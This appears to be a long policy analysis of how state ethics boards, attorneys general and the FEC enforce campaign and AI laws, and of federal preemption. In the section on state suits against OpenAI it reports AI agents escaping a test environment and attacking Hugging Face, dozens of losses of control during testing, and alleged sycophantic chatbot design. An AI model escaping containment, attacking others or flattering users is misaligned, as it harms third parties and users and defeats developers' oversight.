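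The result is not decisive. The study's figures imply a 95 percent range from roughly 0.04 fewer convictions to 0.08 more, against an average of 0.13, so commissions could have cut convictions by about 30 percent without the study detecting it. Convictions are also an imperfect measure, because a good commission might raise them by uncovering crimes, and federal prosecutors rarely care about the late reports that make up most of a board's work. Crider and Milyo could not test whether budgets, staff or legal powers matter, because there was too little consistent data across states, although they doubted that these would make an enormous difference.

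Cordis and Milyo's *Do State Campaign Finance Reforms Reduce Public Corruption?* examined 25 years of corruption convictions and case filings and likewise found no strong evidence that campaign finance laws reduced either. It too measured serious crime, not compliance with the laws themselves.

Repeating the comparison of states with and without commissions would now be difficult. Nine states had no commission when Crider and Milyo wrote, but GLC (2022) found that only Arizona, Idaho and Wyoming lacked an independent ethics body. Researchers would do better to compare commissions with one another.

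### How to isolate expertise

The most informative comparison would be between agencies with similar budgets, legal powers and appointment rules, only some of which employ technologists. Researchers would use an independent audit to establish how many violations of each kind existed, then count how many each agency found. They would also compare how well the agencies caught late reports, which takes little technical skill. If the agencies with technologists were much better at that too, good management would probably explain the difference.

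The competing explanations predict different results when an agency hires a technologist and nothing else changes:

| Main cause of missed violations | What should happen after the hire |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | The agency finds many more wrong audits and false technical documents, and about as many late reports as before |
| Lack of money | It improves a little at everything, as it would with any extra employee |
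| Missing legal powers | It identifies more suspicious cases but proves hardly any more |
| Political control | It improves, except in cases against powerful people |
| Confidentiality rules | It may improve, but the public can't see whether it has |
| Free-speech limits | It brings better evidence to hearings and still loses |

No study appears to have made this comparison for state boards or for AI rules. The nearest equivalent comes from the European Union, whose data protection law, the GDPR, gave similar powers over technology companies to national authorities that differ in money and skill. Early critics blamed weak enforcement on shortages of both. Brave (2020), a browser company, argued that governments had failed to provide technical staff and adequate budgets. The *2021 DPA report* (2021) from the ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, calculated that technology specialists made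 up 9.7 percent of the authorities' 3,014 full-time staff, or about 290 people. Yet the ICCL traced the worst delay to Ireland's authority, which had not sent draft decisions in 98 percent of the major cases referred to it. That delay is at least partly a problem of procedure or will.

*Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* compared 18 of these authorities using a survey, 16 interviews and other records. It used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which scores how strongly each authority shows a feature, such as being well resourced, and looks for combinations of features that go with a result. Some authorities with enough resources and expertise chose to monitor companies widely. Some with little of either chose the same strategy, but their actions did not match it. Authorities whose budgets were linked to the fines they collected carried out many investigations and imposed many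 fines, even when they described their strategy as soft.

These results favor the idea that weak agencies know what they should do but can't do it. They don't isolate the effect of expertise, because the analysis groups resources and expertise together as organizational capacity. Eighteen agencies are also too few to separate causes that tend to occur together, and the study's hypotheses concern patterns, not precise causal effects.

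American accounts combine the causes too. The law firm Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the growth in state attorneys general's technology cases since 2022 to planning, coordination, capacity-building and deeper expertise. All of these probably helped, but a legislature can't tell from the list which to fund.

A cheaper experiment would avoid many of these problems. Researchers could give the same 40 bias audits, 20 of them containing planted errors, to an agency's ordinary staff and to a team with a statistician, with equal time and the same records. If the ordinary staff found two of the errors and the other team found ten, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 70 trials, by a standard test that treats each finding as independent. The experiment would measure only how well each team reads documents, not whether it could discover an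 employer that had published nothing.

New York City may provide some evidence on that harder problem. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city has budgeted six posts for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will examine the tools that city agencies use. If the office finds many tools that agencies left out of their own reports, that would support the prediction that undisclosed use goes unnoticed when an enforcer relies on self-reporting. It would not show whether the office found them because of its technical skill or because it had six people looking. The city was due to set up the office by June 2026, and by September it had announced nothing about the office's work beyond the posts.

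## What the record implies for leaving AI regulation to the states

The boards enforce only a small part of state AI law. Legislatures have given most of the rest to state attorneys general, and some to agencies that already regulate a profession, an industry or privacy. These offices rarely handle anything like a late campaign report, so the boards' record applies to them only in part. The record is still relevant to the debate over whether Congress should stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, because one argument for stopping them is that they enforce those laws badly.

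### Who enforces AI laws in five states

Several of the best-known state AI laws had not taken effect by December 2026.

| State | Law | Start | Enforcer | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act: safety documents from large developers | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| California | Privacy rules on automated decisions | January 2027 | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
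| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act: bans AI built or used with certain harmful intentions, such as unlawful discrimination | January 2026 | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation that a company cannot fix |
| Colorado | Automated Decision-Making Technology Act: duties for companies whose software helps make important decisions about people | January 2027 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
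| New York | RAISE Act: safety documents from large developers | January 2027 | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Ban on therapy provided by AI | August 2025 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 per violation |

Illinois has since added the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Unlike California's act, it requires yearly independent audits, which would give an enforcer a document written by someone other than the developer.

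State AI laws allow much larger penalties than ethics and campaign boards can impose. California's maximum for a large AI developer is 200 times the most its campaign agency can fine for one violation. But these laws are so new that there is little enforcement to judge. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 and never put it into effect. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the state replaced it with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.

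### What Colorado budgeted for enforcement

Colorado's new law gives people the right to ask for meaningful human review when an automated system contributes to a decision against them. In May, *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (McLeer, 2026) estimated for state senators that the Department of Law would need $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post to enforce the law in the first year. New information from the department had lowered the estimate from $100,403 and 0.8 of a post.

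Four tenths of a post is about 830 hours a year, while the enforcement division of the Texas Ethics Commission has 7.4 posts. The comparison understates what Colorado could do, because the attorney general's existing consumer protection lawyers can also take AI cases. But those lawyers have other work, and 830 hours would cover little of a contested case about a lender's software. The $46,190 would not pay for both a lawyer and a machine learning specialist.

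The Colorado Attorney General's Office also received the money when it had rules to write. It had to adopt rules for the act before January, and it decided to write rules for a new chatbot safety law too, though that law did not require any.

The office has told businesses that it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objects that this statement is not binding and does not define the phrase. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks on the Chamber's behalf for a year's delay after the final rules appear, a grace period, or staged starting dates. The objection is reasonable, since companies can't plan around a promise of leniency. But with so little extra staff, the office will have to ignore many violations whether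 or not it announces which ones.

Until 2030 the attorney general must also give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a violation that seems fixable, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The act creates no new right for consumers to sue. A company can therefore wait for the notice and then comply, so the expected fine for a first fixable violation is zero, whatever the maximum is. Texas also gives companies 60 days to fix violations, and its rule has no end date. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, reports that Colorado makes an exception for knowing or repeated violations and that annual enforcement reports will begin in January 2028. Those reports would give outsiders the kind of figures they lack for Texas complaints.

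Colorado's draft rules also address a problem seen in New York City, where employers can decide for themselves that the hiring law does not cover them. The draft contains a presumption about when a system has materially influenced a decision. The Chamber wants the state to narrow the presumption.

### Where attorneys general are stronger than boards

Attorneys general have fewer and richer defendants than the boards do. The main duties in California's act fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, while the boards police thousands of small filers. Such a company is unlikely to run out of money before it pays a fine, which sometimes happens with political committees.

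Attorneys general also go to court routinely, which the Texas commission can't do even to collect a fine. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, eight state lawyers besides the attorney general signed on to the case, more than the Texas commission has for all its enforcement.

Enforcement in Texas depends heavily on what the attorney general wants to pursue. In 2024 the office won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over the company's use of facial recognition, but it now declines to collect most small ethics fines. It also settled that year with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over the company's claims about how rarely the software made mistakes. That case centered on a technical question, how the company had measured the error rate, and Texas brought it under its ordinary consumer protection law. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

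Attorneys general share some of the boards' weaknesses. Texas's AI act requires the attorney general to put a complaint form online. Once someone has complained, the office can demand information about how a company trained and evaluated its system. Enforcement therefore depends on complaints, much as it does at the boards. Technical staff are scarce, at least in Colorado. Most attorneys general are elected politicians who can decline a case for almost any reason.

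### The suits against OpenAI

The largest state actions on AI so far have come from attorneys general who used laws written long before chatbots. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits rest on state consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes them as a coordinated bipartisan effort. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others.

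OpenAI replied that it has built protections that many other AI products lack, and asked states to work on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who joined litigation against Meta in 2023, and all its members except Arizona's attorney general are Republicans. Florida had sued OpenAI in June. More states may join, but most were not in the first wave.

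Meta's case suggests that such suits can lead to large settlements. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That is roughly 33,000 times the fines that California's campaign agency imposed in 2025. The suits against OpenAI have not yet produced a judgment or a payment.

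California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its conduct as a developer. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested the models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30, 47 days before it sued. By comparison, California's campaign agency gives its staff 90 days for settlement negotiations alone.

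The state got that far partly because the victim noticed the attack. Hugging Face told OpenAI about it, and OpenAI then published an account. An attorney general would have much less evidence about a false safety document that led to no public incident.

OpenAI also resisted the investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. It allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If the state's allegations are accurate, even the attorney general of the largest state could not quickly obtain the requested incident records, and a campaign board would have far less leverage.

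### Whether the states needed AI laws

The eight states did not need AI-specific laws to sue. California sued under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, neither of which is specific to AI. The unfair competition law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so a state lawyer can also use it to punish a breach of another statute, including an AI law.

General laws can cover conduct that AI laws miss. California's AI act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents probably met neither test. A company that tells the public its testing is secure when it isn't may still have broken a general law against unfair or fraudulent practices.

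One drawback of the general laws, though, is that penalties depend on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. California courts have often counted the people who received a misleading statement, which favors the state, but they have a lot of discretion. The state is also asking for restitution, the surrender of profits and orders to change how OpenAI works, which could matter more than the penalties.

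General laws also do little before something goes wrong. A consumer protection law does not require a developer to document how it tests its models or log every run, so an investigator may find no record to compare with the company's public statements. AI-specific rules are therefore most useful for creating that record, and the OpenAI suits are weak evidence that states can do without such rules.

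### Federal attempts to override state laws

Preemption means a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state rules by setting its own standard, or by barring them without replacing them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included no general federal rule to replace them. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again through the annual defense bill late that year and failed.

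President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept those laws, and it criticized Colorado's 2024 law by name. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on judges, Congress and how much states need the money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered unduly burdensome.

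Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating its own bill in Congress before Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the federal government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

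The court requirement would put a familiar burden on the government, which would need the developer's test results and someone who could interpret them to show that a catastrophe was imminent, all before the model had done any harm. A federal office with no more technical staff than a state one would be no better able to do this.

### The argument for preemption

The White House and much of the technology industry point out that AI models are national products. A developer can't easily sell one model in Illinois and another in Indiana, so the strictest state may set the rule for everyone, including people who had no vote there. This argument is largely right about developers, and it is the best reason for a single federal standard on how they test their models. It applies less well to an employer in New York City or a campaign mailer in a Montana legislative race, where the state's rule mostly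 affects its own residents.

Business groups also argue that differing state rules cost more than they are worth. Zweifel-Keegan says the thresholds for Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions are vastly different, so a company operating in both states may have to analyze the same software twice. Crenshaw points out that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. That criticism is fair, but the missing estimate also weakens the Chamber's case, because without one nobody knows whether the costs are large. States also copy one another's laws, as Illinois did with its safety law, which limits the differences.

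Another argument is that states lack the skill to enforce technical rules. The boards' record partly supports this, and New York City's review of bias audits supports it more directly. But the states' agencies also lacked staff, powers and the inclination to enforce, so a federal law would help only if Congress gave a federal agency all three.

Preempting state AI laws improves enforcement only if a federal enforcer takes over, and the 2025 moratorium did not provide one. That is a problem for anyone who wants effective national rules, though not for people who oppose all AI regulation and would be content with no enforcement.

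### The argument for state enforcement

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, argues that states have to act because Congress will not. When he signed the state's AI law in July, he said the president and Congress should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were captive to special interests, according to Dougherty. Opponents can answer that declining to regulate is also a decision, and one Congress is entitled to make for an industry that crosses state lines. That answer would be stronger if Congress had voted for it, but 99 senators rejected a ban on state AI laws that included no federal replacement.

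State officials can also point out that they already have the laws and the lawyers to act. The suits against OpenAI support this for large companies whose failures become public. They show much less about whether states can find hidden violations, and they don't yet show whether states can win.

Having many enforcers also means that if one office neglects a violation, another may act. If each of 50 attorneys general has a 5 percent chance of acting against a particular national company, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The real figure would be lower because attorneys general share information, party loyalties and sometimes a draft complaint, so their decisions aren't independent. The calculation also doesn't apply to local violations, since Colorado can't step in if Texas ignores a deepfake in a Texas legislative race.

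Companies can reasonably complain that, under this arrangement, eight courts could each reach a different conclusion about the same chatbot, and a company would have to satisfy all of them. A multistate settlement reduces the problem, but a company may settle a weak case against it just to avoid fighting in so many courts.

Supporters of state regulation also value states' ability to experiment with different rules. Colorado corrected itself by replacing its 2024 AI law before it applied, but it had no results to learn from. People can learn from these experiments only if states publish what happened, and most of the ethics and campaign boards' records are too incomplete to show how many violations the boards missed.

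### The Federal Election Commission as a test

The FEC does the same job for federal campaigns that the boards do for state ones, so it is a direct test of whether a federal enforcer does better. It has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and needs four votes for any official action. In early 2025 two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. The commission lost its quorum on May 1. A third Republican resigned in October to run for Congress, leaving two Democrats.

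The Federal Election Commission (FEC) could no longer open investigations, issue fines, write rules, give formal legal guidance or hold public meetings, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Staff could still publish reports, receive complaints and continue investigations commissioners had already authorized, according to the FEC's inspector general. In fiscal 2025 they processed 88 percent of campaign reports within 30 days, against a target of 65 percent. State ethics and campaign boards are also good at this routine work.

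*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Senate was due to vote on December 7, 2026, on two Republican nominees who would restore the Federal Election Commission's quorum. By then the commission had lacked a quorum for 585 days, longer than the two gaps of Trump's first term combined (266 and 159 days). The gap covered nearly all of the 2026 campaign.

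The commission's acting chair, Shana Broussard, reported that stalled cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. The commission closed an average of 167 full enforcement cases a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025, so clearing 307 would take about 22 months even if no new ones arrived. Roughly a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. If those 100 or so cases resembled the ones the commission closed in fiscal 2025, about 17 would have ended in settlements averaging $41,820. Letting them all expire would cost about $700,000 in penalties.

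A restored quorum of four would be fragile. Every action takes four votes, so any one of the two Democrats and two Republicans could block a case, and one resignation would leave the commission without a quorum again. In November, former Republican commissioners urged the Senate to confirm the nominees quickly because Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, could block Trump's choices "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

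Former commissioners disagree about how much this matters. Weintraub told NOTUS that the paralysis "makes following the law optional". Brad Smith, a Republican former chair, answered that no decent attorney would advise a client to break the law just because the commission lacked a quorum. Both can be right, because cautious committees with lawyers will go on complying while those inclined to break the rules have less reason to hold back.

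### How the FEC handled AI advertisements

The FEC had a chance to regulate AI advertisements while it still had a quorum. In July 2023 Public Citizen asked it to clarify that the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and decided on September 19, 2024, 14 months after the request and less than seven weeks before the presidential election.

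The Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule on AI in a vote of three to one with two abstentions, according to the American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. The commissioners then voted five to one for guidance explaining that the existing ban applies whatever technology someone uses. The chair stressed that the guidance was not binding and created no new prohibition.

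The existing federal ban is narrow. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as barring candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and barring anyone from pretending to represent a candidate to raise money. Neither part appears to cover an independent committee that fabricates a video of a candidate's speech without asking for money, though many states' laws would. The commission may have been right that its statute did not let it go further. Congress would then be responsible for the gap, but the effect on voters is the same either way.

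Eight months after the commission promised to judge AI cases one at a time, it could no longer decide them. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress asked the commission for help on artificial intelligence in July 2026. It had only two commissioners then, too few to adopt a rule.

Federal campaign finance law also shows that preemption can leave rules unenforced when the federal enforcer stops working. The law displaces state law on federal elections and leaves civil enforcement to the FEC. How far it displaces state deepfake laws is unsettled, but a state board can't take over the FEC's ordinary cases while the commission is idle. A complainant can sue an alleged violator directly, but only after a court has found the FEC's failure to act unlawful and the FEC still does nothing. Few people will use this option for violations such as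 late reports, because it means paying for two lawsuits.

### Speed, fines and collection

Even with a quorum, the FEC did not clearly do better than a well-run state agency.

| Measure | FEC | California's campaign agency |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 250 (January 2026) | 109 (2024-25) |
| Annual budget | $80.9 million | $19.6 million |
| Fines imposed | $1.65 million (fiscal 2025) | $543,539 (2025) |
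| Fines per $1,000 of budget | About $20 | About $28 |
| Speed | 61% of cases resolved in fiscal 2025 took 15 months or less | 80% of cases opened in 2025 had closed by mid-2026 |

The comparison is rough. Fines are a poor measure of an agency whose main job is disclosure, and the FEC could impose them for only seven months of fiscal 2025. The FEC also processes far more data, about 503 million transactions in the 2024 election cycle. The speed figures cover different kinds of cases and count them differently. But fiscal 2025 was a good year for the FEC's speed. In fiscal 2022, only 22 percent of the cases it resolved had taken 15 months or less, which the commission blamed on an earlier loss of its quorum.

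The FEC's staff also fell 17 percent in the 15 months to December 2025, to its lowest level since 1990, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The commission asked Congress for $87.8 million for 2027, while the White House budget office proposed $73.9 million. Greenwood reports that the agency lost an estimated 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in fiscal 2026.

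The FEC does better at collecting money. In fiscal 2025 it took in $1.55 million in cash and assessed $1.64 million in fines, according to its financial report. Some of that cash paid older debts, so the two figures don't give a collection rate. At the end of the year people still owed it about $1.64 million, and its accountants expected to lose a third of that. This is a much better position than Texas's or Rhode Island's, and probably similar to California's. But the FEC (2026) recorded no penalties from October through December 2025, and being good at collection matters little without new penalties to collect.

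### How far the FEC's example goes

The FEC is a hard test of federal enforcement because Congress designed it so that neither party could use it against the other, which leads to deadlock. Its commissioners also regulate the people who confirm them and set their budget, as state ethics commissions do. Congress has less of a personal stake in keeping an AI regulator weak, and it could let that regulator act without votes from both parties. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, already works this way.

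An AI regulator would face other pressures, though. The companies it regulated would have far more money than a congressional campaign, and a president who disliked its work could leave seats empty, as happened at the FEC for more than nine months before Trump named anyone. An agency with a single head would avoid deadlock, but that person could stop enforcement nationwide. A federal AI enforcer might still succeed, but the FEC's record shows that federal status alone does not guarantee staff, speed or willingness to act, and that a failure at the federal level is harder for others to make up for.

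The main argument for preemption, that companies need one rule, is compatible with the main argument for state regulation, that there should be more than one enforcer. Congress could write a single standard for AI developers and let state attorneys general enforce it, as it did with children's online privacy in 1998. Companies would still face differing interpretations and politically motivated suits, but they would have one set of duties to meet. If the federal agency were idle, enforcement would slow, but the states could continue it.

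## Ways to make AI rules enforceable by small agencies

A state legislature can make an AI rule easier to enforce without waiting for Congress. The least expensive way is usually to change what the rule requires, but the legislature can also give the agency money and powers or let others share the work.

### Duties that staff can check by looking

Staff can check a label with a saved copy of the advertisement, as they could in Colorado's cashier video case. Determining whether an advertisement needed a label at all is more expensive. A legislature could make advertisers answer much of that question by adding a line to the spending report that campaigns already file, where they state whether AI generated or altered the depiction of a real person. A false answer would be a false report, which boards already punish.

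The agency would have to do little more than change its form to add the new line. But many filers would probably write "no" if nobody checked, judging by Texas's contractor forms, so the board would need to demand the editing files behind a few dozen randomly chosen "no" answers each year. Spending reports often arrive after an advertisement has run, so the line would help prove a violation but not stop one.

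A label that is easy to check may still give voters little information. Goldberg (2025) points out in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* that state laws generally require advertisers to disclose that they manipulated content, not whether it is false. Goldberg has proposed labels that also identify which part of an advertisement AI made. Staff could check for this detail just as easily.

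### A presumption against people who keep no records

Colorado presumes that AI made an advertisement if the respondent can't explain how it was made, but the presumption ends once the respondent answers at a hearing. A legislature could make the presumption last by tying it to a duty to keep records. Anyone who pays for a political advertisement would have to keep the editing file, the AI prompts and the invoice for two years. If an advertiser kept nothing, a hearing officer could presume AI use until the end of the case.

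Campaigns already keep receipts, so the extra cost would be small. People who merely repost a video should be exempt. Colorado's version has hardly been tested, because the label in the state's first decided case had already disclosed the use of AI. A longer-lasting presumption would be easier to challenge as a burden on speech. A dishonest advertiser could also still hand over fake files.

### Fixed penalties

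A clerk could impose a fixed penalty, subject to appeal, on the day staff measure the label. Texas penalizes late reports in much the same way, at almost no cost per case. The legislature should cap the total, because penalties in Rhode Island and Georgia grew without limit. It could also halve the fine for an advertiser who corrects the label within a day, to treat honest mistakes more gently than deliberate ones.

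A fixed penalty also has to be set with the state's minimum for collection in mind. In *Texas House Bill HB5182*, Zwiener (2025) proposed raising the basic fine for a late report from $500 to $1,001, probably to exceed the $1,000 minimum at which the attorney general then accepted unpaid late fines for collection. The office has since raised its minimum to $15,000, so even at $1,001 a filer could ignore 14 fines before the state would try to collect.

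### Short deadlines before an election

Most states with deepfake laws rely at least partly on court orders to stop a deceptive advertisement in time. Goldberg describes a dilemma for campaigns, which must either ask for the order almost as soon as they sue, before the two sides have exchanged evidence, or wait for the evidence while voters go on seeing the advertisement.

A board could avoid part of the problem by ruling quickly only on violations it can see. It could rule on a missing or undersized label within a week, publish the finding, and leave the fine and any dispute about intent until after the vote. This would take staff time in the busiest weeks of the year. A mistaken finding days before an election could also hurt a candidate in a way no appeal would repair, which is a good reason not to rush harder questions.

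A rule's time limits also affect how easily a small agency can enforce it. California's AB 2839, which a judge struck down, applied from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it. Goldberg calculates that the periods for one general election and the special primary and special election that followed run together without a break from July 8, 2024, to June 28, 2025, or 355 days. Goldberg recommends 60 days before an election, which is easier to defend in court and gives a small office a defined period to plan for.

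### Power to collect fines

In June 2026 the Texas Ethics Commission asked legislators for clear authority to sue for unpaid fines, using its own staff or hired firms, and suggested nonfinancial consequences for people who do not pay. State Representative Zwiener had proposed much of this in the 2025 bill, which did not become law. The bill would have let the commission hire outside lawyers without the attorney general's approval and pay collectors up to 30 percent of what they recovered. Collectors could have taken over debts that the attorney general had not acted on for six months. The bill would also have barred people with unpaid ethics fines from running for office and stopped candidates from paying the fines with political contributions.

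Under these terms, a collector who recovered a $500 fine could have kept $150. Collectors could not have sued, so the commission's lawyers would have had to file any lawsuits. Since suing over small fines loses money, a board with this power would do best to file a few suits each year against debtors whose campaign accounts show they can pay.

The ban on candidacy might work better than lawsuits, since it applies when politicians most want something from the state. But the bill made no exception for a fine under appeal, so a candidate would have had to pay a wrongly imposed fine or stay off the ballot. The ban also wouldn't affect consultants or outside groups. The commission can take smaller steps without new powers, and it plans to accept payment online and notify filers electronically as soon as they miss a deadline.

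### Guaranteed money and fees

Politicians who dislike a board can shrink it by cutting its yearly budget. A legislature can make this harder by writing a minimum sum into permanent law. California voters did so for the state's privacy agency in the California Privacy Rights Act of 2020, which set aside $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. A guaranteed minimum gives the state less flexibility in a bad budget year. The agency may also spend the money badly, and the sum can become too small if the legislature keeps adding duties.

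Fees bring in money and give the agency a list of the people it regulates. In California, data brokers, companies that sell personal information, must register and pay a yearly fee. But fees also create work, as the $50 committee fee did for California's campaign agency.

An agency can also fund itself partly from fines. South Carolina's commission keeps the fines it collects, and European privacy authorities with budgets linked to fines investigated a lot. But this kind of funding can tempt an agency to pursue people who pay easily. Zwiener's bill limited that temptation by reserving only the fines that people had not paid voluntarily. The money could go only to further collection work, so it would have paid for collectors but not investigators.

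### Hiring technologists

At least six states were hiring technologists for privacy enforcement in mid-2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* (2025). A guest on a Lawfare podcast later estimated that "20, maybe" state attorneys general had some technical staff. Some of those staff are investigators who happen to have a technical background.

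California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, has had the strongest results from this approach. Its enforcement head, Michael Macko, told Bloomberg Government that lawyers and technologists had examined how companies handled people's privacy requests, whereas earlier cases had relied on reading companies' policies. He cited the cases against the carmaker Honda and the clothing retailer Todd Snyder. CalPrivacy's *State Collaboration Continues Growing as Vermont Joins Consortium of Privacy Regulators* (2026) lists fines of $632,500 for Honda and $345,178 for Todd Snyder. Fines against Ford, Tractor Supply and the ticketing company PlayOn Sports bring the total to about $3.8 million, roughly seven times what the state's campaign agency imposed in 2025.

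CalPrivacy regulates much richer companies, so the comparison is weak evidence of skill. Macko was also describing the work of his own office. Still, these cases depended on how companies' systems worked, which a lawyer reading a privacy policy might have missed. Technologists can also save both sides time. An Oregon state lawyer told Bloomberg Government that technologists help enforcers judge whether it is technically possible to meet a demand for records.

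In February 2026 CalPrivacy went further and opened an Audits Division to find violations that most consumers lack the time, knowledge or access to notice (CalPrivacy, 2026). The division has auditors and research technologists. It may arrive unannounced and, if a business does not cooperate, issue a subpoena or seek a warrant, according to slides from CalPrivacy (2026). Its first audit of a whole sector covers gig economy platforms, according to the law firm Skadden's *CalPrivacy’s New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026).

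The division has not published results and is still working out its methods. In August it asked researchers how to tell whether a company used a prediction about a consumer in a decision. New York City faces much the same question with hiring software, and even an agency with specialists doesn't have a ready answer.

Bloomberg Government found that some states had set money aside for this, while others were drawing on budgets that other litigation had already stretched. JCOTS (2025), a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, concluded that the state attorney general's office could become a leader in technology enforcement if it modernized, and supported a dedicated unit.

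An agency that can't afford a technologist can borrow one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest asking the state's digital service team, borrowing experts from other agencies or universities, or inviting U.S. Digital Response, a nonpartisan group that helps governments for free. New York City's consumer agency failed to use the free help available to it, so an agency's procedures should specify the kinds of cases in which staff must ask for help.

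### Software that screens filings

Screening software of the kind Texas plans to use could find reports that contradict each other, or payments to firms that sell AI video.

The software may cost less than the staff time needed to check what it finds. Suppose a board receives 30,000 reports a year and 300 of them have serious errors. A tool that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest would flag 285 bad reports and 891 good ones. At 20 minutes each, checking all 1,176 would take 392 hours, about a quarter of one person's year. That may be worthwhile, since nobody reads most reports now. But if the board sent accusations without checking the flagged reports, about three in four would be wrong.

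### Letting private people sue

Indiana's deepfake law lets the affected candidate bring a complaint. In New Mexico, the attorney general, local prosecutors, other people depicted and groups representing voters can also act, according to Goldberg. Private suits require little from the state beyond court time, and a candidate has a stronger motive than any board to act quickly.

The person who sues bears the cost, which is a serious problem in local races. Goldberg notes that a small campaign may struggle to pay a lawyer for an emergency order, and recommends letting city and county prosecutors bring cases. The standard of proof can also be high. Arizona's civil remedy requires clear and convincing evidence that the person knew the content was false and meant both to injure the candidate and to mislead. As of twelve days before the election, nobody had sued over the Washington mailer.

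Private suits have gone further against AI companies, where the alleged injuries are severe enough to attract lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports five new private complaints in one week of October. Four came from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, which had already filed a dozen. California courts have combined many of these cases into one proceeding, which reduces the risk of contradictory rulings within the state.

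Opponents can use broad rights to sue to harass a critic. A legislature could limit this by making people who bring baseless suits pay the other side's legal fees.

### Auditors and outside evaluators

Under a licensing system, the state would approve auditors, companies would pay them, and the agency would check the auditors' work instead of every company's. Illinois and New York City already require independent audits, though New York City does not license its auditors. Licensing would let the state penalize auditors who approve bad work by revoking their licenses.

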